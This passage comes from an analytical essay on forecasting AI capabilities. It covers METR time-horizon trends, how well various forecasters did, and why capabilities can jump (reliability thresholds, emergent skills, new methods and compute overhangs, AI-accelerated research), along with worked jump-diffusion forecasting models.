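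*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold a year before 2024. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate Faisal reports. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but no slowdown had appeared by November.

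Forecasters can also overcorrect. Cotra originally gave an 80% chance that the year-end time horizon would be under 40 hours. After Opus 4.6, she guessed that it would pass 100 hours. A 40-hour time horizon in late November would be close to the upper end of her first forecast and well below her second. At the recent rate, going from 40 hours to 100 takes nearly five months.

The measurements became poor just as the trend seemed to steepen. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so the estimate for a model that could do nearly all of them had no clear upper limit. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. There were also few tasks of some lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 that took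 between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, and points out that developers could raise their results by training on similar work.

The doubling time appears to be more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which a model reaches a given level by a little over four months. The analysis could not test whether METR timed stronger people on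 the harder tasks, which might change the slope.

### Who forecast well

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored about 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI researchers and other experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

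| Indicator | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
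| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

One unexpectedly fast period could account for all five misses in the table, because better models raise all of the indicators together. Most of these people were also not extrapolating mechanically, so the figures Todd published in March 2025 as a "continuation of trend" to the end of 2026 are a cleaner test of trend extrapolation. He judges that about three were on track and three or four were too slow.

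He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued. He also misread percentages. On a curve like Epoch's sigmoid, a rise from 2% to 4% represents nearly as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Better extrapolation would have fixed the second error but not the first, because a few months of data fit both a temporary speedup and a lasting one.

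Faster curves were sometimes wrong too. *AI 2027*, a scenario from AI Futures Project, projected an 80% time horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 was released with a horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, called that strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would improve on it eightfold that year. The commenter was right about 2025, since no model reached even three hours until April 2026. The scenario was a few months too early on this measure, while the forecasters who expected three hours at the end of 2026 were about eight months too late. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed.

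Forecasts of the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and he finds none. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

### Does the trend describe real work?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also objects that the trend lines may be accurate for benchmarks and still greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He finds that extrapolated time horizons at 80% success are 33 times those that OpenAI measured for the same models on its own staff's work, and 41 times those at Google. For *AI 2027*, the ratios are 111 and 114. He also estimates that the best model on 1 September had a time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that agents inside OpenAI and Google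 reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

The larger figure in each pair is a METR-style estimate that Naam converted from an Epoch index score, so his ratios include any conversion error. Ho and colleagues found that the index explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons among models that METR had tested. That is a close fit, but applying it to other models is a further extrapolation.

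OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, is the source of Naam's OpenAI figure. OpenAI's data can also be checked at another point on the curve. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The 50% time horizon in OpenAI's own work must therefore be around two or three hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. The gap at this level is roughly 13 to 20 times, smaller than Naam's but still large.

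One likely cause of the difference is that some requests at work are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If one in ten is, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 56% of them to reach 50%. Critics raised this objection with Naam, and also suggested that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic, for which he had little data, may be far ahead. An Anthropic lead could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare each company's agents with the best model anywhere, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare like with like.

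OpenAI's announcement two months earlier, in September, sounds much more favourable. It described a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both accounts can be true, since an agent may finish some tasks that take a person three days and still fail one in five that take 15 minutes.

Others had noticed the problem earlier. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) asked why AI had not automated more work if it could do hour-long tasks, given that most emails take less than an hour to write. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* pointed out that no model in METR's original study had scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, which METR itself considered closer to real work. Newsroom America reports that METR's latest tests, which include judging philosophical arguments, show the same weakness.

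The size of the gap matters less to forecasters than whether it is changing. If real work always lags benchmarks by a factor of 33, they can still use the trend with a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months at the recent rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the time horizon inside OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, forecasts of AI's effect on research should use the slower trend. But four months is a short period, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as their agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. OpenAI did report in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex work.

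The success rate that matters also depends on who is using the model. An employer may need 80% or more, because someone has to find and fix the failures. An attacker looking for a flaw in a hospital's software can discard a hundred failures and use one success. Naam's figures are therefore a good reason to expect slower automation of office work, but little reason to think the hospital is safe.

### Where straight lines are enough

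Extrapolation has done best on broad measures over short periods. Surprises in different fields partly cancel out in an index, and over a year, shocks and errors in the estimated rate have little time to add up. Even when reasoning models arrived, the Epoch line was only slightly too low a year later. An organisation budgeting for next year's general-purpose AI could reasonably start from such a line, refit it every few months and plan for both the recent rate and the older one.

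Trend extrapolation has done much worse on single tasks. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to rise from 32% at the end of 2026 to 97% in 2030. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, actual scores rose about four times as fast, measured on the kind of S-curve Epoch uses. Scores reached 94% more than three years earlier than he expected, even though his forecast for this test had been more optimistic than most.

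Trend extrapolation doesn't account for new methods because the past data contain no trace of them. Greenblatt saw this limit in his own forecast, where he thought that if AI fully automated its own research before 2028, the most likely route was a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. Extrapolating from a 170-day doubling time excludes such a breakthrough, so forecasters who want to include that possibility have to add jumps to the model.

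Trend extrapolation can also miss thresholds, where a smooth rise in a score produces an abrupt change in what people can do. *General capability* observes that for a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero is transformative, and later improvements matter much less. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had estimated a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. The FrontierMath curve contained no information about the size of that gap.

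## What can make a narrow capability jump

An AI's ability in one field could jump for at least four reasons. Gradual improvement can carry a model over a threshold, a skill can appear abruptly as models grow, developers can find a better method, and AI can speed up the research that improves it. These causes give very different amounts of warning, and some improve many abilities at once.

### Gradual improvement that crosses a threshold

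Many tasks are chains of steps in which one mistake spoils the result. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of finishing *t* steps without an error is *p*^*t*. A 100-step task succeeds 0.6% of the time at 95% reliability per step, 37% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%. Going from 95% to 99.9% raises the agent's score on a test of single steps by less than five points, but takes it from nearly always failing the full task to succeeding often enough that an employer might rely on it.

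Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps that a model can complete at a success rate of *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time can complete a task of about 14 steps with a 50% success rate. At 99% reliability the length is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles this length, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the length grows exponentially, as METR's time horizons do. The time-horizon chart shows no jump, and the change is abrupt only for people who depend on a task of one particular length.

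Under the formula, success on a task rises from 10% to 90% as the time horizon grows 22-fold, however long the task is. That is about four and a half doublings, or 16 months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Real agents' success rates seem to rise more gradually. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones, whereas the formula implies a factor of about three. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that success on office tasks falls even more gradually as tasks get longer.

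A planner who knew the number of steps and the error rate could predict this kind of threshold. But few real tasks divide neatly into steps, and measuring an error rate of one in a thousand takes thousands of trials. The risk of failure may also change during a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, suggested that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person, which would give every agent a half-life. Ord dropped that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis of METR's data suggested that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

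*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that plotting success rates against task length can't establish whether an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Suppose some tasks are much riskier than others, but each task's risk stays constant. The long tasks that succeed are mostly the safer ones, so the overall success rate drops more slowly than a single constant risk would predict, and the risk seems to decline. In Zhao's experiments, two models were less accurate even on the same opening steps when asked for twice as many steps in total. Long tasks may therefore be harder from the beginning, in which case results on short tasks would make them look easier than they are.

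The choice of curve matters most for work that requires high reliability. Ord compares two curves that fit METR's data about equally well and finds that one gives a 99% time horizon a twentieth as long as the other's. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the curves differ by almost 16 months on when an agent becomes reliable enough for such work.

#### When agents can correct their errors

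An agent that can repair its mistakes doesn't need to get every step right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an unrepaired error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs anything, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and around half of those still contain an error. If it makes errors at the same rate but has a 25% chance of repairing them at each step, about 60% survive, most of them free of errors.

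AI agents seem to have plenty of room for this kind of improvement. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the crucial error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model did the labelling, and the sample leaves out runs in which agents recovered and succeeded, so it overstates how bad agents are at recovering in general. Still, acting on evidence that is already available is a narrow ability, and an agent that gained it might improve abruptly at long tasks.

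Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of keeping a running total and planted mistakes in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more mistakes they planted, the more new ones the models made. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not.

Repeated attempts can correct errors without any improvement in the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, have a model attempt each step several times, until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right one is

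1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With 95% reliability and a lead of three votes, the error rate per step falls from one in 20 to about one in 6,900. Success on the 100-step task rises from 0.6% to almost 99%, for little more than three times the computation. Meyerson and colleagues used the method with a fairly small model to complete more than a million steps without an error on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs.

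The puzzle suits the method unusually well because it divides into tiny steps, and the model usually gets each one right. Voting helps much less if every attempt makes the same mistake, or if nobody knows the steps in advance. When the method works, the jump comes from how people divide the task and combine the model's attempts, so an evaluator who tested only a single agent would have no warning of it.

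### Skills that appear abruptly as models grow

AI developers can predict fairly well how a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, will fall as they add computing power and data. Individual skills are harder to predict. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

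Arithmetic is one example of a sudden jump. As training compute grew over several orders of magnitude, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 still scored close to zero at adding, subtracting and multiplying small numbers. Scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² training operations. Google's LaMDA improved in the same way, but only at 10²³. GPT-3 also did no better than chance on a test of judging how a word was used in context, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design but used several times more compute, later did better than chance.

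Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that harsh scoring creates the appearance of a jump. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model earns a point only if every digit is right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its score rises from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. The model's accuracy per digit improves smoothly, but its score rises more sharply because it must get every digit right, just as it must get every step right in the chain described earlier.

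Wei and colleagues had already raised part of this objection. On six of their emergent tasks, loss improved in small models while scores stayed near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete because abilities also seemed to emerge on multiple-choice questions, where an answer isn't a chain of parts.

For a planner, the two sides differ mainly over how much warning there is. The change is abrupt for the user in either case, because an accountant has no use for a total with four correct digits out of five. But if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a forecaster could have seen the change coming by tracking accuracy per digit.

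Later work found that scoring explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large multiple-choice tests by the probability a model gave the correct answer, a measure that can change smoothly. Performance still rose only after the model's loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in miniature models too, so they don't require enormous scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that sharp changes do occur in smooth measures and inside models, but that researchers still can't tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

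Chance in training can also make a capability seem to jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models whose training differed only in its random starting conditions, and tested whether they could add longer numbers than those they had trained on. At many sizes, most models did either well or badly. Someone who trained only one model at each size might therefore see a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on which runs succeeded. If large models behave the same way, a forecast should give the probability that a skill has appeared by a certain size, rather than an exact size at which it must appear.

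#### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

Loss can fall smoothly even if every skill arrives suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, each of which it has either learned or not. Some units are useful far more often than others, and a model learns the most useful ones first. If the *k*-th unit is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(*α* + 1), then after a model has learned *n* units, the part of its loss that further learning could remove is proportional to

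*n*^−*α*

This is a power law, the same smooth curve that developers observe.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles that appeared with different frequencies. Small neural networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. They chose an *α* of 0.4, which makes the 100th most common puzzle about 630 times rarer than the most common one. When a network learns that rarer puzzle, it goes from failing it to solving it, but its average loss barely changes. A dangerous skill that is rare in ordinary text could appear just as abruptly, with almost no effect on a broad measure of performance.

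Real language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues found that predictions of some individual words and word fragments improved suddenly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. They suggest that predictions of the latter kind draw on many units at once, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to refute. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) provides better evidence for hidden jumps. It grouped examples by how their losses changed during training and found frequent breakthroughs that did not show in the average loss.

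On this theory, a forecaster would need to know how far down the list a skill lies, but nobody has such a ranking for skills like finding software flaws. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that a model's size and its supply of fresh data jointly limit how many skills it can learn, and that repeating the same text doesn't supply new rare ones. A developer who acquires a large new collection of legal drafts or security reports might therefore cause a jump in that field without making the model bigger.

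Some methods give advance notice. Barez and colleagues describe one that uses fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a chosen task. Fine-tuning makes a skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. Researchers measure how much earlier it appears as they add examples, then use this to predict whether the skill will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute. If the compute in a developer's training runs doubled every seven months, the method would give up to 14 months of warning. But researchers must first think of the skill and have examples of it. Barez and colleagues also caution that researchers have found nearly all of the warning signs inside models after training, when they already knew what had happened.

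### A new method, and resources waiting for it

The clearest jump from a new method came in protein structure prediction, which means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Every two years, a contest called CASP gives research groups the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. Judges score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how much of the protein is close to its true position.

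The best team's median score on the hardest proteins, which have no known relative to copy from, stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, raised it to about 59 in 2018 with its first AlphaFold. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall, about as accurate as many laboratory measurements.

The size of AlphaFold 2's jump depends a lot on where the trend begins. Scores rose by more than nine points a year between 2016 and 2018, and at that rate AlphaFold 2 arrived only about one year early. The average between 2006 and 2018 was about 1.6 points a year, and at that rate it arrived roughly 16 years early. An attentive forecaster in 2018 had reason to expect fast progress, because the first AlphaFold had already broken the old trend. But they would hardly have expected the problem to be largely solved at the next contest.

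AlphaFold 2 took in a protein's sequence, related sequences from other organisms and any similar known structures. The first AlphaFold predicted distances between parts of the protein, and a separate procedure then found a shape that fitted them. In AlphaFold 2, a single neural network produced the shape directly, so DeepMind could train the whole system to get the final shape right.

Most of the data and hardware AlphaFold 2 needed already existed. Biologists had spent half a century determining protein structures, and DeepMind trained the system on about 170,000 of them from a public database. Training took a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, which was modest computing power for a large AI laboratory at the time. Researchers call such a stock of unused resources an overhang. A new method that can use an overhang lets people benefit from years of accumulated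 data and hardware at once.

An overhang of available compute can make a jump much larger. As a rough example, suppose a new training method is as useful as a fourfold increase in compute, and its inventors have tried it on only a sixteenth of the compute they own. The method itself is worth two doublings of compute, and running it on all their hardware adds four more. If compute normally doubles every seven months, the method alone equals 14 months of compute growth, and using all the hardware raises that to 42 months. Further progress then has to wait for new hardware or another idea.

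Reasoning models are a more recent example. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved 12% of the problems in that year's AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, solved 74% four months later. The new training signal was reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers after long written reasoning. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an existing model this way, the model's AIME score rose from about 16% to 71%.

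The effect on long chains of steps was even larger. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete four steps of their running total in one go, while R1, the reasoning version, could complete more than 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed over 2,100. A change in method had reduced the errors per step, and this gain compounded over many steps. Yet these same models pushed Epoch AI's Capabilities Index only slightly above its trend.

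Parts of the reasoning method had been public for years. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that asking a model to write out intermediate steps helped only models trained with more than about 10²³ operations. Someone who had tried it on a smaller model could reasonably have dismissed it. An easy precaution is to retry failed methods on each new generation of models, since a method that did nothing two years ago may work now.

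We can estimate how big a jump an overhang allows, because chips and databases can be counted, but we can't tell when the discovery that triggers it will come. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, makes this kind of argument for AI as a whole, though he doesn't use the word "overhang". He estimates that a system with the abilities of a human brain would need about 10¹⁵ operations a second to run, 10²⁴ operations to train and as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime. He argues that developers already have these resources for most tasks but lack the right algorithm.

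Erdil then tries to estimate the probability of finding it. He takes 10⁴⁵ operations as an upper limit on evolution's search, and assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between there and what people have used so far. The total used might grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the 15 to 19 remaining orders of magnitude. That gives a chance of up to 20%, which he halves to 10% to allow for errors in the model, though he adds that the true figure should be significantly higher. The estimate depends mostly on the assumption of equal chances, which nothing in the history of AI supports in particular. His argument is more persuasive as a warning against predicting future abilities from present ones. He points to a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, which did not mention programming, mathematics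 or image generation.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Whether a feedback loop between AI and AI research makes progress accelerate depends on a race between better researchers and harder problems. Economists often write the growth rate of a technology as

*g* = *c* × *S*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of the technology (such as the efficiency of AI software), *S* is research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

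Suppose AI does all of the research and doubling *A* doubles the research effort *S*, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Progress accelerates if the ratio *λ*/*β* is above one. If the ratio is below one, problems get harder faster than the researchers improve, and the growth rate falls.

Passing that test doesn't guarantee a sudden jump. Suppose *λ* is one and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With a ratio of 1.25, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, so five doublings take almost four years instead of the five they would take at a constant pace. With a ratio of three, they take about two and a half years, and with a ratio of 0.8, more than seven. Planners would experience the acceleration as a jump only if the ratio were well above one or the first doubling were already fast.

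Computer chips show that the ratio can be high. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) estimated that keeping chip density doubling at its usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort had therefore doubled about four times while density had doubled about 20 times, which implies a ratio of around five. This did not lead to runaway progress, because better chips did not automatically supply more chip designers. Better AI software might itself add to research effort, but there is no comparably long record of effort and results from which to estimate its ratio.

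Several bottlenecks could stop the loop even if the ratio is favourable. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If progress depends equally on AI labour and on a fixed stock of hardware, the exponent on labour is halved, and the ratio has to exceed two. More efficient software would ease this limit somewhat by letting the same chips run more experiments. Large training runs also take months, and building a chip factory takes years.

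Work that still requires people also limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster and the rest is unchanged, research as a whole goes only about five times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could make it no more than ten times faster. Automating 99% of the work would raise that ceiling to a hundred times, so automating the last few tasks raises it far more than automating the first ones. Slow, steady automation could therefore end in a fairly abrupt acceleration, a threshold effect inside the feedback loop. OpenAI's agents still fail too often at delegated research to be near that point.

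Feedback should give more warning than a new method does, because research has to speed up before its products improve. People inside AI companies will notice the speedup first, and a government will learn of it in time only if those companies measure it and report the results.

### Which jumps stay in one domain

A method tied to one field's data produces the narrowest jumps. AlphaFold 2 relied on the geometry of proteins and a database of their shapes, and it did not improve theorem proving. Skills that appear with scale may also stay narrow, but not always. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes rival accounts in which learning one skill leads to others, or broad training teaches the prerequisites for a specialised skill. If those accounts are right, jumps should cluster in related tasks, and a jump in one kind of software analysis would be a reason to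 test the other kinds immediately.

A broad improvement can produce narrow jumps when tasks need different levels of reliability to become practical. Better error correction, for example, helps with every long task, but short office tasks might become practical first and month-long engineering projects much later. People in each field would then see a separate jump, even though the underlying ability had improved smoothly.

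How widely a new training signal improves AI capabilities depends on where developers can supply it. Reinforcement learning on final answers works well where a computer can check the answer, which is why reasoning models brought such large gains in mathematics and programming. It works less well in fields where experts disagree about what a good answer is. A reliable automatic judge for legal drafting could bring the same gains to that field, so such a judge is more important to watch for than any single legal benchmark.

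Feedback starts in AI research but could spread furthest, because better AI software can improve every product built on it. A jump in a model's ability to run machine-learning experiments is therefore a warning for other fields, unlike a jump in protein prediction.

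## Forecasting models that allow for jumps

The simplest jump model takes a steady trend with ordinary noise and adds one more term for the jumps:

*C*(*T*) = *C*₀ + *μT* + *σW*(*T*) + (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*ₙ)

- *C*(*T*) is capability *T* years from now, and *C*₀ is capability today.
- *μ* is the drift, the amount of ordinary progress in a year.
- *σW*(*T*) is ordinary noise. *W*(*T*) is a random walk whose typical size is the square root of *T*, so *σ* is the typical size of the noise after one year.
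- *J*₁, *J*₂ and so on are the sizes of the jumps, and *n* is how many happen within *T* years.

The first three terms are the random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs. The number of jumps is random too. If jumps arrive independently at a fixed rate of *R* a year, the chance of exactly *n* jumps in *T* years is

e^(−*RT*) × (*RT*)^*n* / *n*!

and the chance of none is simply e^(−*RT*).

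### A worked example

Suppose an AI ability will become dangerous after five more years' worth of ordinary progress, and the noise in its progress is 0.5 per square-root year. One forecaster uses a smooth model with a drift of 1.4. Another uses a drift of 1 and adds jumps worth four years of progress each, which occur at a rate of 0.1 a year. The jumps add 0.4 a year on average, so both forecasters expect 2.8 years' worth of progress in the next two years.

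In the smooth model, the noise after two years is typically about 0.7. Capability passes the threshold only if noise adds at least 2.2, more than three times the typical amount, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. The jump model has an 82% chance of no jump, in which case capability almost certainly stays below the threshold. It has a 16% chance of exactly one jump, which takes capability to about 6 and past the threshold 92% of the time. Including the small chance of two or more jumps, the total chance of passing the threshold is about 17%.

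A forecaster might try to get the same result by widening the error band. The table includes a smooth model with enough noise to match the jump model's overall spread.

| Years from now | Smooth model | Smooth model, wider noise | Jump model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.001% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 13% | 17% |
| 3 | 18% | 37% | 26% |
| 4 | 73% | 59% | 44% |
| 5 | 96% | 74% | 70% |

The wider band's figure is fairly close to the jump model's at two years, but less than a tenth of it at one year. The wider band also implies a 7% chance that AI will be less capable in two years than it is today, which is hard to believe.

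From the fourth year on, the jump model gives a lower chance of a dangerous ability than the smooth model does, because there is a 67% chance that four years will pass without a jump. A planner who looks only at the most likely date would get a later one from the jump model, and would miss the 17% chance of a dangerous ability within two years.

The forecast depends on how much jump sizes vary, as well as on their average. If many jumps are small and a few are very large (an exponential distribution with the same average of four years), the two-year chance falls from 17% to about 9%, because many jumps are too small to reach the threshold. For a threshold ten years ahead, the same change raises the chance from about 1% to 3%, because one very large jump can cover the whole distance.

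### What a quiet record shows about the jump rate

All of these figures depend on the rate of 0.1 a year, which is only an illustration. At 0.01 a year, the two-year chance is about 2%.

A domain's own record is usually too short to estimate the rate by counting past jumps. At 0.1 jumps a year, the chance of eight years without one is e^(−0.8), or 45%. Even at 0.37 a year, more than one jump every three years, the chance is about 5%. A forecaster who had seen only those eight years without a jump would also estimate the drift at 1 instead of 1.4 and, using a smooth model, would put the chance of passing the threshold within two years at about one in 90,000.

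Bayesian statistics offers a way to use a quiet record without reading too much into it. The forecaster starts with a range of plausible rates, called a prior, and updates it as the years pass. A convenient choice is a Gamma distribution, which has a shape *a* and a rate parameter *b*, measured in years. After *t* years with *n* jumps, the chance of at least one jump in the next *τ* years is

1 − ((*b* + *t*) / (*b* + *t* + *τ*))^(*a* + *n*)

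With a shape of 1 and a rate parameter of 5 years, the prior average is one jump every five years, and the chance of a jump in the next two years is 29%. Eight years without a jump lower that chance to 13%, but don't justify a forecast near zero. If there had been one jump in those eight years, the chance would be 25%.

The prior has a large influence, though. With a rate parameter of 50 years, the same record of no jumps gives 3%. The historical base rates can't determine which prior to use, because they count jumps of ten years or more and the example concerns smaller ones.

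Pooling similar domains helps more. Observing ten domains for eight years each gives 80 years of data, and if none of them jumped, a rate above about 0.04 jumps per domain per year is implausible. Pooling assumes that the domains have similar rates and that their jumps are independent. Independence is doubtful for AI, since reasoning models improved at mathematics and programming together. When one method improves several domains at once, ten records may hold little more information than two or three.

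Pooling also separates the chance of a jump in a particular domain from the chance of a jump in any domain. If ten domains jump independently, each at a rate of 0.1 a year, there is an 86% chance that at least one will jump within two years. This combined probability matters more to a government, which has to be ready for jumps in all ten domains, than to a hospital, which may care about only one.

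### When one improvement hastens the next

The basic model keeps the jump rate fixed, which can't be right if AI speeds up AI research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, let the rate rise with capability. Each improvement multiplies capability by a fixed factor, and the wait for the next one is random but gets shorter on average. When research effort improves faster than problems get harder, the waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time (an "explosion"). No real system can do that, so the equations stop being useful at that point.

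Randomness doesn't change whether the explosion happens in this model, but it replaces a single date with a spread of dates. The spread depends on how large each improvement is. Li and colleagues set the starting pace at roughly one doubling every 4.5 months and take their measure of feedback from earlier estimates. They stress that these settings are illustrations and not a forecast of AI. With them, the formulas give the following:

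| Size of each improvement | Average time to explosion | Typical spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 months | 2 months |
| Doubling | 19 months | 7 months |
| Tenfold | 25 months | 16 months |

The date is fairly predictable when progress comes from many small improvements, which average out, but not when it comes from a few large ones. Li and colleagues prove that uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks only in proportion to the time left. When the improvements are doublings, a date expected in 19 months has a spread of seven months, and one expected in two months still has a spread of about three weeks.

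The model also shows how late a warning could come. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell an accelerating series from a steady one. For a 5% error rate, their approximation gives about 29 improvements of 10% each, or about eight doublings. The eight doublings take almost 17 of the 19 months on average, which leaves about two months. The 29 smaller improvements take 11 of the 17 months, which leaves about six. Real observers would do worse, because the calculation assumes that they see every improvement as it happens and know the original pace.

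Feedback can also begin gradually or all at once. *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020), a post by Sammy Martin, modifies an older model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to compare the two. If *I* is the intelligence of an AI system, its growth is

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *s* × *f*(*I*) × *I*) × *I*

Here *c* is the steady effort of human researchers and *s* is the strength of self-improvement. The function *f* is the share of the system's intelligence that it can usefully apply to improving itself. It rises from 0 to 1 along an S-curve centred on the level that Martin identifies with AGI, and *d* sets the steepness of the curve. Self-improvement switches on instantly if *d* is infinite, but if *d* is small, AI helps a little with research long before it can take over the research.

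Martin found that gradual feedback makes AGI arrive earlier. In one run with a small *d*, AGI arrived at time 1.5 with gradual feedback, compared with just after 2 with an instant switch, because early help from AI had already sped up research. In another run, he scaled the results to the world economy, which doubles about every 23 years. Gradual feedback produced successive doublings of nine years, four years and about one year, while the instant switch produced two 23-year doublings and then one of about a year.

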